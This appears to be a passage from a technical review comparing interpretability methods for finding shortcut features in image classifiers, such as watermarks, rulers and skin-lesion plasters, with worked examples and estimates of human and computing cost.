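DORA can also work without a dataset, by generating synthetic pictures that activate each neuron, which helps if the training data are secret. In an example from Bykov and colleagues, the synthetic picture for one neuron in a CLIP model (a network trained on captioned pictures) suggested that the neuron responded to *Star Wars*. ImageNet has no *Star Wars* pictures, so the neuron's top ImageNet pictures were misleading.

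The DORA paper tested whether the distances reveal foreign concepts by training a ResNet-18 on 200 classes of photographs and ten classes of handwritten digits, then giving the distances between its 210 outputs to five outlier-detection algorithms. The table shows the AUROC for picking out the ten digit classes. The first column uses the ordinary correlation between activations, and the other two use DORA's distance between pairs of neurons.

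| Algorithm | Correlation | Real pictures | Synthetic pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angle-based detector | 0.63 | 0.91 | 0.82 |
| Feature bagging | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| Isolation forest | 0.87 | 0.94 | 0.76 |
| Local outlier factor | 0.53 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| One-class SVM | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Average | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.89 |

DORA's distances did better on average, but the choice of algorithm mattered at least as much, and an auditor has no known examples like the digits for testing which algorithm works. White digits on a black background also differ from photographs much more than a watermark on a carton does. The digits were whole classes with their own outputs, while a shortcut is a feature somewhere inside the network.

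The version with real pictures is especially likely to miss rare features. In their main comparisons, Bykov and colleagues used 50 blocks of 200 pictures, or 10,000 in total. If the 13 watermarked pictures of the running example were spread among 1.3 million, a random sample of 10,000 would contain 0.1 of them on average. The pictures that most activated the watermark neuron would then almost certainly show something else. Larger blocks would help, and so would synthetic pictures if the watermark were recognisable in them.

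Bykov and colleagues report that outlying neurons in popular vision models often represented undesirable concepts, although some represented unusual features relevant to the task. DORA does not distinguish between these two kinds of neuron. It also measures activation rather than relevance, so an auditor still has to test whether the model uses the concept an outlying neuron responds to.

### Searching neurons with words

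Looking at reference images takes most of the time in these methods. SemanticLens (Dreyer et al., 2025) uses a vision-language model such as CLIP for much of this work. These models turn images and texts into vectors, and an image's vector is close to that of a text that describes it.

For each neuron, the software collects the pictures that activate it most and crops them to the parts that contribute most to its activation. It then uses the vision-language model to compute a vector for each crop and averages the vectors. The average, *ϑ*, represents what the neuron responds to. Dreyer and colleagues found that 30 pictures per neuron were enough for a stable average on ImageNet. An auditor can then type "watermark" and get the neurons whose averages are closest to the word's vector.

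For a fuller audit, the user writes one list of valid concepts for a class and one of spurious concepts. The neuron's score for a list is

*a* = max [cos(*t*, *ϑ*) − cos(*t*₀, *ϑ*)],

where *t* is the vector of a concept on the list, *t*₀ is the vector of an empty text, and the maximum covers the whole list. Suppose a neuron has a cosine of 0.28 with "palm tree", 0.19 with "curved horns" and 0.22 with the empty text. If these are the best matches on the two lists, its spurious score is 0.06 and its valid score is −0.03. CRP then shows how relevant the neuron is to the class. The neurons to worry about have a positive spurious score and high relevance.

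Dreyer and colleagues demonstrated this on the "ox" class of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. Their valid concepts included curved horns, a wide muzzle and a large muscular body. They found that some of the relevant neurons matched these concepts, while others matched palm trees, carts and Indian people. Many training pictures show farmers ploughing with oxen.

They then used an image generator to make pictures with these features but no ox, and compared the network's "ox" scores for them with its scores for real pictures of oxen. With only one of the three features in a picture, the AUC was above 0.98, meaning the real oxen nearly always scored higher. With all three, it fell to 0.91, and "ox" was among the network's top five predictions for more than half of the pictures. Testing each feature separately would therefore have understated the problem.

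In 26 more classes, some of the relevant neurons always represented spurious or background features, such as snow for "shovel" and children for "screwdriver". This shows how widely the network uses context, but high relevance doesn't mean that snow alone would make the network predict "shovel".

### What a list of expected concepts can miss

In the ox audit, the researchers could test for palm trees, Indian people and watermarks because they had already found neurons for all three in an earlier layer, by manually inspecting neurons that matched none of their labels. (The paper gives the number 179 both to the neuron for Indian people and to one for long-furred animals on grass, so either the neuron responds to both or one of the numbers is a mistake.) SemanticLens made this easier by setting aside the neurons that matched a label, but a person still had to interpret the rest.

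The number of neurons that match neither list varies between networks. VGG-16 had many, partly because they responded to several concepts at once. If a neuron responds to both dogs and watermarks, for example, the average of 15 dog vectors and 15 watermark vectors may not be close to the vector for either word.

In the running example, only 13 pictures have the watermark, so at most 13 of a neuron's 30 pictures could show it. Unless the neuron also responded to other lettering, the remaining 17 would shift its vector towards something else. An auditor searching for rare features should probably use fewer pictures per neuron, although this would make the average noisier.

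The vision-language model can also fail to recognise a feature. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* criticises automatic labelling for depending on a fixed vocabulary and missing subtle concepts that CLIP does not represent. For skin lesions, Dreyer and colleagues used a CLIP model trained on such images. A specialised model may not exist for less common types of image, and any such model's training data may contain the same artifacts.

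### Shortcuts without a neuron of their own

Dreyer and colleagues audited a VGG-16 that distinguished melanoma from other skin lesions. They found neurons for rulers, blue plasters and reddened skin, and removed 40 of the layer's 512 neurons as spurious. The network remained highly sensitive to the artifacts. Adding a red tint to pictures of non-melanoma lesions still lowered accuracy by more than 20%, so the neurons they had labelled evidently accounted for only part of the network's reliance on colour. Only retraining on altered pictures greatly reduced the sensitivity.

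Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2025), in *An XAI-based Analysis of Shortcut Learning in Neural Networks*, studied this problem directly with a measure called the neuron spurious score. It requires pictures in which someone has marked the area of a known spurious feature. For neuron *i*, the score is

*s*ᵢ = (1/*N*) Σⱼ |*B*ᵢⱼ ∩ *M*ⱼ| / |*B*ᵢⱼ|,

where *N* is the number of pictures, *B*ᵢⱼ is the area that the neuron's Grad-CAM map highlights in picture *j*, and *M*ⱼ is the area of the spurious feature. If a map highlights 40 cells and 30 of them lie on the feature, that picture contributes 0.75.

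The method was applied to skin-lesion classifiers that relied on coloured patches. Nearly half of the benign training cases had such a patch, and none of the malignant ones did. In a ResNet-18, neurons in the penultimate layer scored from 0 to 0.8. Those with low scores consistently responded to the lesion and those with high scores to the patch, while those in between responded to one or the other depending on the image.

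Removing the neurons with scores above 0.7 raised accuracy on malignant lesions with a patch from 37% to only 40%. Retraining just the final layer on data balanced between the groups raised accuracy on the worst-performing group to 71%, although the neurons' average spurious score hardly changed. How the network combined its neurons therefore mattered more than the few neurons that responded only to the patch.

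Le and colleagues also looked throughout the network for connections that made it respond to the patch. Using data without patches, they trained a mask that kept 80% of the weights and switched off the rest. The resulting network treated pictures with and without a patch almost identically, but its accuracy on malignant lesions without a patch fell from 57% to 49%, apparently because the switched-off connections had also carried information about cancer.

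The researchers found no clear group of neurons for the coloured patch in a vision transformer. The average score was 0.23 for skin lesions and 0.14 for Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. They attribute the low scores to attention, which lets a transformer combine information from the whole image. Some attention heads linked parts of the lesion to the coloured patch.

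The scores are weaker evidence of mixing than this suggests. A map that highlighted random places would score about the fraction of the picture that the feature covers. In Waterbirds, the background usually covers most of the picture, so widely spread maps should score well above 0.14. Some low scores may come from neurons whose maps highlight nothing, since these count as 0. Le and colleagues acknowledge that limitations of the heat maps may also explain some intermediate scores. Even so, removing neurons from the ResNet had little effect, which shows that an auditor can't expect every shortcut to have its own neuron.

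### Separating mixed concepts with sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder tries to undo this mixing. It is a small network that rewrites the activations of a layer as a combination of many features, of which only a few are active at a time. For a list of activations *x*, it computes

*z* = *f*(*W*ₑ*x* + *b*ₑ) and *x̂* = *W*ₔ*z* + *b*ₔ.

The list *z* contains the strength of each feature, and *x̂* is the reconstruction of *x*. The function *f* sets most entries of *z* to zero, for instance all the negative ones. Each column of *W*ₔ is the direction of one feature in the latent space. The standard version learns its weights and constants by minimising the average of

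‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + *λ* Σᵢ |*z*ᵢ|.

The first term penalises inaccurate reconstructions, and the second penalises activating many features or activating them strongly. A larger *λ* gives fewer active features but a worse reconstruction. Another version, TopK, drops the second term and keeps only the *k* most active features.

Suppose a layer has two neurons but represents three concepts. A dog produces activations in the direction (1, 0), cardboard in the direction (0, 1) and a watermark in the direction (0.6, 0.8). The first neuron responds to dogs and watermarks, and the second to cardboard and watermarks. A picture with only a watermark has the activations (3, 4). An autoencoder could reconstruct this perfectly as 3 units of dog and 4 of cardboard, with a penalty of 7*λ*, or as 5 units of a watermark feature, with a penalty of 5*λ*. The second penalty is smaller, so training favours a separate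 feature for the watermark, provided that the autoencoder has enough features.

Some evidence suggests that the resulting features make sense to people. In *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, people, including sixteen non-experts, rated features and neurons without knowing which was which, and found the features easier to interpret in every layer. *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) tested whether features from DINOv3, a vision model, matched known visual concepts that were not used in training. Sparse autoencoders did better than k-means, principal components and a form of matrix factorisation on almost all measures. Neither result shows how many of a model's concepts an autoencoder finds.

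### Frequent features first

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this on artificial data whose true features they knew. They created 3,200 features in a 100-dimensional space and made some much more common than others, as in real models. They then trained four kinds of autoencoder on the data. All four explained about 71% of the variance, which looks respectable, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. Almost all the recovered features were among the most common.

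This makes rare shortcuts harder to find. The features' frequencies ranged from about 0.0003% to 6% of the samples. If the autoencoders had recovered features strictly from most to least frequent, the cut-off would have been around 3% for the three weaker kinds and 0.1% for TopK. The watermark in the running example occurs in 1% of its class but only 0.001% of a dataset with 1,000 such classes. By this rough comparison, a TopK autoencoder trained on that class alone might find the watermark, but one trained on the whole dataset would probably miss it. A real vision model has far more dimensions, and its features do not occur independently, so the true cut-offs could be quite different.

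Korznikov and colleagues also compared trained autoencoders with versions that had some weights fixed at or near random values. On language models, the random versions did almost as well on standard tests. For example, they scored 0.87 on interpretability, compared with 0.90 for the trained ones. An autoencoder can therefore produce features that look meaningful without having found the ones the model uses.

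Their check on a vision model was much smaller. They compared rare features from trained and random autoencoders by eye, in four layers of a CLIP model. In two of the layers, some of the trained features were clearer, while many in the other two were ambiguous. This comparison does not measure how well autoencoders work for vision. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the usual tests and do not claim to prove that autoencoders fail. Still, an auditor should not take a readable feature as proof that the model uses it.

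Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, found a related problem in a small artificial model. Even with a well-trained autoencoder, 2 of the 22 features that matched a true direction never activated when their concepts were present. If this happened to a watermark feature in a vision model, looking for pictures that activate it would not reveal the watermark.

### Tracing a class score back through the layers

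Autoencoders also increase the number of things to inspect. A common vision transformer, ViT-B/16, has 768 activations per token in each layer, and researchers may replace them with several thousand features. For *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, people annotated 6,600 features across three models, a sample of only 200 per layer.

One way to reduce the work is to start from the prediction. The residual replacement model applies a TopK autoencoder to the residual stream, the running total to which each layer of a transformer adds its output. It selects the features in the last layer that most influence the class score, then the features in the previous layer that most influence those, and so on back to the first layer. The result, called a circuit, can have just three features per layer and takes a few seconds to compute for one picture.

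The researchers tried this on seven ImageNet classes with shortcuts that Neuhaus and colleagues had found. In the circuit for a freight car, the last-layer feature for the class depended on features for graffiti, containers and wheels. Switching off one spurious feature per class raised the mean AUC, measured as for Spurious ImageNet, from 0.854 to 0.904, while ImageNet accuracy fell only from 0.849 to 0.848. SpuFix reached a mean AUC of 0.917.

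One feature per class achieved about four fifths of SpuFix's improvement, so for these classes the autoencoder had isolated much of the shortcut. That is encouraging, given the poor results with single neurons. But the researchers already knew about the shortcut and chose pictures that contained it. An auditor who started from a random hummingbird picture might get a circuit without the feeder. Even if the feeder did appear, the auditor would have to recognise it as a problem.

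### Flagging features that rarely accompany the class

In *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, Chen, Li and Peng (2026) propose a rule for finding suspicious features automatically. They use cross-layer transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but learn to reproduce the computation of the transformer's layers. A feature in one layer can contribute to the output of all later layers, so the learned weights show how strongly one feature promotes another, regardless of the image.

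For an earlier feature *s* and a later feature *t*, this weight is

*w* = (Σₗ *d*ₗ) · *e*,

where *d*ₗ is the direction in which *s* writes to layer *l*, the sum covers the layers between the two features, and *e* is the direction to which *t* responds. Features that have nothing to do with each other can have a large weight by accident. Chen and colleagues therefore multiply *w* by the share of cases in which both features are active.

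To check that these adjusted weights matter, they took 50 ImageNet classes and replaced the ten most important features of each with their average values. The table shows the resulting accuracy for three transformers:

| Features replaced | CLIP | DINO | Supervised |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| Ten at random | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| Top ten by original weight | 0.48 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
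| Top ten by adjusted weight | 0.22 | 0.62 | 0.44 |

The adjusted weights identified important features better than the original ones in all three models, although the advantage was small for DINO.

To find shortcuts, Chen and colleagues choose a feature that strongly influences the class score and compare it with the earlier features that promote it. They measure how often each pair is active together in pictures of the class from ImageNet and two other collections, which should reduce the influence of any one collection's bias. They consider an earlier feature with a high weight spurious if it is rarely active together with the chosen feature, and a genuine part of the class if it often is. An earlier feature that is often active but has a low weight doesn't help to distinguish the class.

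In a supervised ViT-B/16, the rule flagged graffiti for "freight car" and bird feeders for "hummingbird", which agrees with the findings of Neuhaus and colleagues. These two well-known cases show that the rule can work, but not how many shortcuts it would miss or how many false alarms it would raise. A person still has to look at the pictures that activate a flagged feature to find out what it represents.

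The adjustment can rank rare shortcuts too low. Suppose graffiti has an original weight of 8 and is active together with the class feature in 5% of cases, while containers have a weight of 2 and are active together with it in 60%. The adjusted weights are 0.4 for graffiti and 1.2 for containers, so the shortcut drops below the legitimate feature. Ranking by the original weight would avoid this but bring back the accidental connections, which are most likely to mislead when two features are rarely active together, as in the pairs the rule is meant to flag.

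The rule can miss common shortcuts. Using three collections helps only if their biases differ, and photographs of ice hockey pucks probably show players in all three. The rule would then treat the players as a genuine part of "puck", although Neuhaus and colleagues found that a network could predict "puck" in pictures without one.

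## The methods compared on one model, and what each costs

Most of the results so far come from different networks, so they don't show whether one method finds what another misses. Pahde and colleagues ran several methods on one ResNet-50, which sorts photographs of skin lesions into eight types. The photographs come from ISIC2019, a collection of about 25,000 images. Some contain well-known artifacts, such as coloured plasters near benign lesions and rulers beside malignant ones. The comparison covers only pictures of melanoma.

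### Rulers, black circles and a bluish tint

SpRAy on ordinary heat maps found a group of pictures with a black circle around the lesion, which comes from the microscope. The circle is in much the same place in each of these pictures, so comparing pixels works well for finding it. SpRAy on the relevances of an inner layer found the circle too, and also a group of pictures with rulers. When the researchers marked the ruler pictures in the scatter plot of the ordinary heat maps, the pictures were spread all over it, so someone who inspected every group in that plot would still have missed the rulers.

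The other two methods compared neurons in the same layer. DORA found outlying neurons for rulers and for white hair, and the map of neurons by relevance found rulers and a bluish tint. These are examples, so a method may have found more than the paper mentions. The researchers confirmed that a method had missed something only for the rulers in the pixel plot. They did not test whether the network's predictions depend on the hair or the tint. A bluish colour can be a real sign of melanoma, so a dermatologist would have to judge whether the tint is a spurious correlation.

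### Where the methods disagreed

Pahde and colleagues also tried the methods on other networks and on artifacts they had inserted themselves. For the inserted artifacts, they measured accuracy on normal test data and again with the artifact in every example, which shows how much the network relied on it:

| Artifact and network | Accuracy, normal and with artifact | SpRAy, inner layer | Neuron map | PCX |
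|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black circle, ResNet-50 | 87%, 28% | Separate group | Separate group | Own prototype |
| Timestamp, ResNet-50 | 97%, 60% | Separate group | Group, not clearly apart | Own prototype |
| Timestamp, vision transformer | 93%, 42% | Not reported | Not reported | No prototype |
| Brightness, VGG-16 | 83%, 52% | Separate group | Not visible | Own prototype |
| Brightness, vision transformer | 80%, 25% | Separate group | Not visible | Own prototype |
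| Noise in heart recordings | 96%, 94% | Group, not apart | Separate group | Own prototype |
| Insertion tube, VGG-16 | Not tested | Group, not apart | Group, not apart | Own prototype |
| Pacemaker, VGG-16 | Not tested | Separate group | Separate group | No clear prototype |

The timestamp and the tube appear in pictures of the digestive tract, and the pacemakers and added brightness appear in chest X-rays. Accuracy on the heart recordings hardly fell because the noise affects only one of 23 diagnoses, but false positives for that diagnosis rose from 0% to 43%.

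No method worked every time. The neuron map missed brightness, and SpRAy did not separate the noisy heart recordings from the others, probably because half of the class had the noise. PCX gave these recordings their own prototype, which covered exactly half of the test data. But PCX found no prototype for the timestamp in the vision transformer, although that network relied on it heavily. It also spread the pacemakers over several prototypes, and the only sign of them was one neuron with high relevance in most of those prototypes.

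The test was not blind. The researchers had inserted some of the artifacts and knew the others from earlier work, so they could use that knowledge to choose which layer and groups to inspect. For brightness, they used PCX to choose which neurons to highlight on the neuron map, but the pictures for those neurons were still hard to interpret. They conclude that they detected every artifact they considered, but this doesn't show what share of unknown shortcuts an auditor would find. They also don't report how much time they spent or how many false alarms they had.

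### Finding the other affected pictures

A cluster may contain only some of the pictures with an artifact. Pahde and colleagues propose training a CAV on these first examples and ranking all other pictures by *w* · *a*(*x*), which measures how strongly the concept appears in each. A person checks the top of the list and corrects the labels, and the software retrains the CAV. These steps repeat until the labels stop changing.

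The researchers measured how well such a ranking works on unseen pictures and compared it with ranking by a single neuron, the best one on a validation set. The table shows average precision for the last two of ResNet-50's four blocks:

| Artifact | CAV, third block | Neuron, third block | CAV, fourth block | Neuron, fourth block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plaster | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| Ruler | 0.92 | 0.70 | 0.88 | 0.65 |
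| Black circle | 0.86 | 0.26 | 0.91 | 0.54 |
| Timestamp | 0.96 | 0.83 | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| Pacemaker | 0.83 | 0.20 | 0.77 | 0.95 |
| Brightness | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.90 |

CAVs usually did better than single neurons because they can combine many neurons. The main exception in ResNet-50 was the pacemaker, for which one neuron in the fourth block beat the CAV. In the vision transformer, the gap was sometimes very large. For plasters, average precision was 0.96 with a CAV and 0.08 with the best neuron.

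The same comparison may explain why the neuron map of VGG-16 didn't show brightness. In the four layers tested, the best single neuron reached an average precision of only 0.04 to 0.47, while CAVs reached at least 0.97. The network clearly represented brightness, but apparently across many neurons.

AUROC can make these rankings look better than they are. In the third block, the best pacemaker neuron had an AUROC of 0.94 but an average precision of 0.20. Suppose 10 of 1,000 pictures have an artifact and a ranking puts them in places 41 to 50. AUROC is 0.96, because the ten outrank almost all the other pictures. Average precision is only 0.12, because a person going down the ranking has to look through 40 pictures without the artifact before reaching the first one with it.

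The rankings also turned up ruler and pacemaker pictures that the existing labels had missed, and one picture with barely visible ink. But the researchers trained the CAVs in this experiment with the datasets' artifact labels, so the results don't show how well the cycle works when it starts from a handful of pictures in an impure cluster.

### Human time for an audit of ImageNet

The methods differ most in what a person has to look at. The table below assumes 1,000 classes with 1,300 training pictures each and a layer of 2,048 neurons. It also assumes that a person spends five seconds on each heat map, instead of the minute used in earlier calculations, and one minute on each group, prototype or neuron. Only the last row uses a measured time.

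| What a person looks at | Number | Time for each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every heat map | 1.3 million | 5 seconds | 1,806 hours |
| Enough random maps per class for a 95% chance of seeing a 1% shortcut | 267,000 | 5 seconds | 371 hours |
| One map per neuron per picture | 2.7 billion | 5 seconds | 3.7 million hours |
| Ten SpRAy groups per class | 10,000 | 1 minute | 167 hours |
| Eight PCX prototypes per class | 8,000 | 1 minute | 133 hours |
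| Ten outlying neurons per class | 10,000 | 1 minute | 167 hours |
| Ten principal components per class | 10,000 | 4.5 seconds | 13 hours |

The 13 hours is the labelling time that Neuhaus and colleagues reported. Much of the apparent advantage over SpRAy and the neuron map comes from assuming that each of their items takes a minute. At 4.5 seconds each, 10,000 SpRAy groups would also take about 13 hours, and at a minute each, the components would take 167 hours. The reduction in items from 1.3 million to about 10,000 is a more reliable saving, but the auditor has to rely on the software to have selected the right 10,000.

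These totals also grow differently as the dataset grows. If every class had twice as many pictures, reading every heat map would take twice as long, but reading ten groups per class would take the same time. Doubling the number of classes would double both times. DORA's human time doesn't have to grow with the number of classes, because one map can cover the whole layer. If 5% of the 2,048 neurons were outliers, checking them for a minute each would take under two hours.

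### Computing time

Published run times vary with the hardware and software, but they show which methods are practical. For satellite pictures, *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025) reports an average of 0.12 seconds for a Grad-CAM map, 0.38 for LRP and 28.63 for LIME, which hides parts of the picture in many combinations. At those speeds, maps for 1.3 million pictures would take 43 hours with Grad-CAM, 137 hours with LRP and 14 months with LIME.

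*What You See is What You Classify* (2022) found similar differences on ResNet-50. Grad-CAM took 90 seconds for 1,000 pictures, while three methods that repeatedly alter the picture took between 3.7 and 26.7 hours. The paper's own method took 47 seconds, but it first needed up to two days to train a separate network to produce the maps. This training is needed once for each model and dataset, so the method saves time only for someone who needs a great many maps.

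Processing pictures in batches can make LRP much faster. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* reports run times for CRP that work out to about 40 pictures per second. At that rate, all of ImageNet's training pictures would take about nine hours on one graphics card. SpRAy, PCX and the neuron map can all use the same relevances, so an auditor who has computed them for one method can try the others with little extra computation. Making a separate heat map for every neuron and picture would take about 16 months, because there would be 2.7 billion maps and the published speed is 64 per second.

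Comparing the explanations adds little computation. SpRAy needs about 845 million similarities for all of ImageNet. A single neuron map needs only about 2.1 million, but making one for each class, as Pahde and colleagues prefer, takes 2.1 billion. At 1,300 pictures per class, those 2.1 billion similarities take about 2.7 trillion multiplications. One forward pass of a ResNet-50 takes roughly 4 billion, so running 1.3 million pictures through the network takes almost 2,000 times as many multiplications as the comparisons.

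The principal-component method takes the least human time in the table but probably the most computing of these practical methods. Neuhaus and colleagues made a synthetic picture for each of 128 components in each of 1,000 classes, using 200 optimisation steps per picture. That is 25.6 million steps, each with a forward and a backward pass. At 40 steps per second, this would take about a week on one card, not counting the time to train the robust network.

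### Tuning, false alarms and repeated audits

The totals above assume the auditor has already chosen the layer and settings. Looking at ten SpRAy groups in each of three layers would raise the human time from 167 hours to 500. Computing time would grow less, because the SpRAy software from Anders and colleagues stores intermediate results and recalculates only the steps that a new setting affects.

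*CENDRe* (2026), a paper on finding concepts in time series, gives rare figures for the computing time that tuning takes. Extracting concepts took 68.5 hours on graphics cards for the main experiments, and exploratory and repeated runs took another 30. Versions of the method that chose the number of concepts automatically were six to nine times as fast as methods that had to try five fixed numbers. *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026) found that the number of pictures affected total running time much more than the number of concepts tested.

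False alarms take time even when each one is quick to dismiss. In CRP's user study, participants recognised 89.1% of the predictions that depended on a shortcut and wrongly flagged 27.4% of those that didn't. If 50 of 1,000 predictions depended on a shortcut and the same rates applied, a reader would flag about 45 of them correctly and 260 others wrongly. So 15% of the flagged predictions would depend on a shortcut, or 8% with Grad-CAM's rates. Experts might do better, and most pictures lack the kind of conspicuous border that participants could blame for a prediction.

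Findings that pass inspection still need testing. Neuhaus and colleagues kept 322 of the 10,000 components they inspected. Testing one could involve collecting pictures that show the feature without the object. If each test took 15 minutes, testing them all would add about 80 hours to the 13 hours of labelling.

The auditor has to repeat part of this work for each new version of the model. The computer has to recalculate all activations and relevances, and a neuron that responded to watermarks may now respond to something else. Labels showing which pictures contain a watermark remain valid, and the auditor can use them to train a new CAV.

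Neuhaus and colleagues also transferred labelled components to other networks. For each spurious component, they find the direction in the new network that varies most closely with it across the class's training pictures. This needs no new labels and worked even for networks with quite different designs. However, it transfers only known shortcuts, so an auditor would still have to search for ones that only the new network uses.

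### Comparison table

The hours in this table are for ImageNet and depend on the assumptions above. "Relevances" means the nine hours of computing that several methods can share.

| Method | Shortcuts it shows well | Shortcuts it tends to miss | Computing | Human effort | Needed beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single heat maps | Common, visible features away from the object | Rare features, colour casts, watermarks across the object | 9 to 137 hours with LRP | 371 hours for a sample, 1,806 for all | Nothing, but the reader must recognise the problem |
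| SpRAy on pixels | Tags, borders and circles in a fixed place | Features that move or occur in nearly every picture | Relevances, 845 million comparisons | 167 hours | Clustering settings |
| SpRAy on an inner layer | Rulers, plasters, brightness | Complex features such as gender, very small groups | Same as on pixels | 167 hours per layer | A suitable layer |
| CRP | Features that overlap the object | Features absent from the pictures explained | Relevances, then under a second per prediction | About 20 neurons per prediction | Predictions worth explaining |
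| PCX | Common features, including blur and brightness | Rare features that do not become outliers | Relevances, fitting the prototypes | 133 hours, plus outliers | A layer and the number of prototypes |
| Top five neurons per class | Strong, frequent features | Features further down the list | One pass over the data, altered pictures | 8 to 11 hours for one reader, 310 for paid workers | A robust network |
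| Principal components | Features that trigger a class by themselves | Rare features, features that overlap the object | About a week | 13 hours, plus a second check | A robust network |
| Neuron map | Rare features with their own neurons | Brightness, features spread over many neurons | Relevances, 2.1 million comparisons per class | 167 hours | A suitable layer |
| DORA | Concepts unlike the rest of the layer | Rare features, if the sample of pictures is small | Activations or synthetic pictures, 2.1 million comparisons | Under 2 hours per layer | A suitable layer |
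| SemanticLens | Features that people can name | Features that the vision-language model doesn't recognise | Relevances, about 61,000 picture crops | Writing lists, checking unmatched neurons | Lists of valid and spurious concepts |
| Sparse autoencoder | Concepts that share neurons | Rare features | Training the autoencoder | Thousands of features per layer | A rule for choosing features |
| CAV | More pictures with a known feature | Anything the auditor does not suspect | One pass over the data, a small classifier | Collecting examples | Pictures with and without the feature |

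### The running example

A reader who spends five seconds on each heat map needs 22 minutes to view the 267 maps required for a 95% chance of seeing the watermark in the running example. Viewing all 1,300 maps in the class takes 1.8 hours and includes the 13 with the watermark. The reader could still overlook the watermark because it crosses the centre of the picture, where relevance looks normal. CRP would make the lettering easier to recognise, but the reader would need to examine about 20 neurons for each picture.

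The watermark suits SpRAy on pixels because it is always in the same place, but the result depends on how strongly the network relies on it. Suppose any two ordinary heat maps have a cosine similarity of 0.5, and the watermark accounts for half of the squared length of a map containing it, with the rest resembling an ordinary map. Two watermarked maps then have a similarity of 0.75, while a watermarked map and an ordinary one have 0.35, so the 13 watermarked maps should form a group. If the watermark accounts for only a tenth, the similarities are 0.55 and 0.47. With 1,287 ordinary maps in the class, many would then by chance be closer to a watermarked map than the other watermarked maps are, and the group would probably disappear.

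PCX would probably not give the watermark its own prototype. However, the 65 least typical predictions might include all 13 pictures, and checking them takes about five and a half minutes.

A neuron for the watermark would almost certainly not be among the top five. If it added 5 points to the class score in the 13 pictures and nothing in the others, its average contribution would be 0.05, far below that of a neuron that added 0.5 points in every picture. Principal components are more likely to pick up rare but strong features. The watermark would account for as much variance as a feature in 20% of the pictures if it shifted the activations four times as far. But an auditor would probably still reject the component because of the overlap with the object.

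The neuron map is more promising if the network has a neuron that responds to little besides the watermark. If the network spread the watermark over many neurons, as VGG-16 apparently did with brightness, no single neuron might stand out. DORA would probably miss the watermark too, unless it used synthetic pictures or a much larger sample.

SemanticLens can find watermarks only if someone thinks of them first. An auditor might list them as a spurious concept for every class because they are a well-known problem, but with only 13 affected pictures, the neuron might still not match the word "watermark".

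Suppose one of these methods finds eight of the 13 watermarked pictures. The auditor can train a CAV on them, using other pictures of the same class for comparison, and use it to rank the remaining 1,292 pictures in the class. If the ranking works as well as it did for rulers, the other five should be near the top. Ranking all 1.3 million training pictures would show whether other classes have the watermark too, but the list would be less reliable. If 0.1% of the ordinary pictures scored higher than the watermarked ones, about 1,300 of them would come before any watermarked picture.

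The auditor could then paste the watermark onto one picture from each of the other 999 classes. Running these pictures through the network takes less than a minute. If many of the predictions change to the watermarked class, the network has learned a serious shortcut. If none do, the watermark was probably a false alarm, even if it stood out clearly in the explanations.
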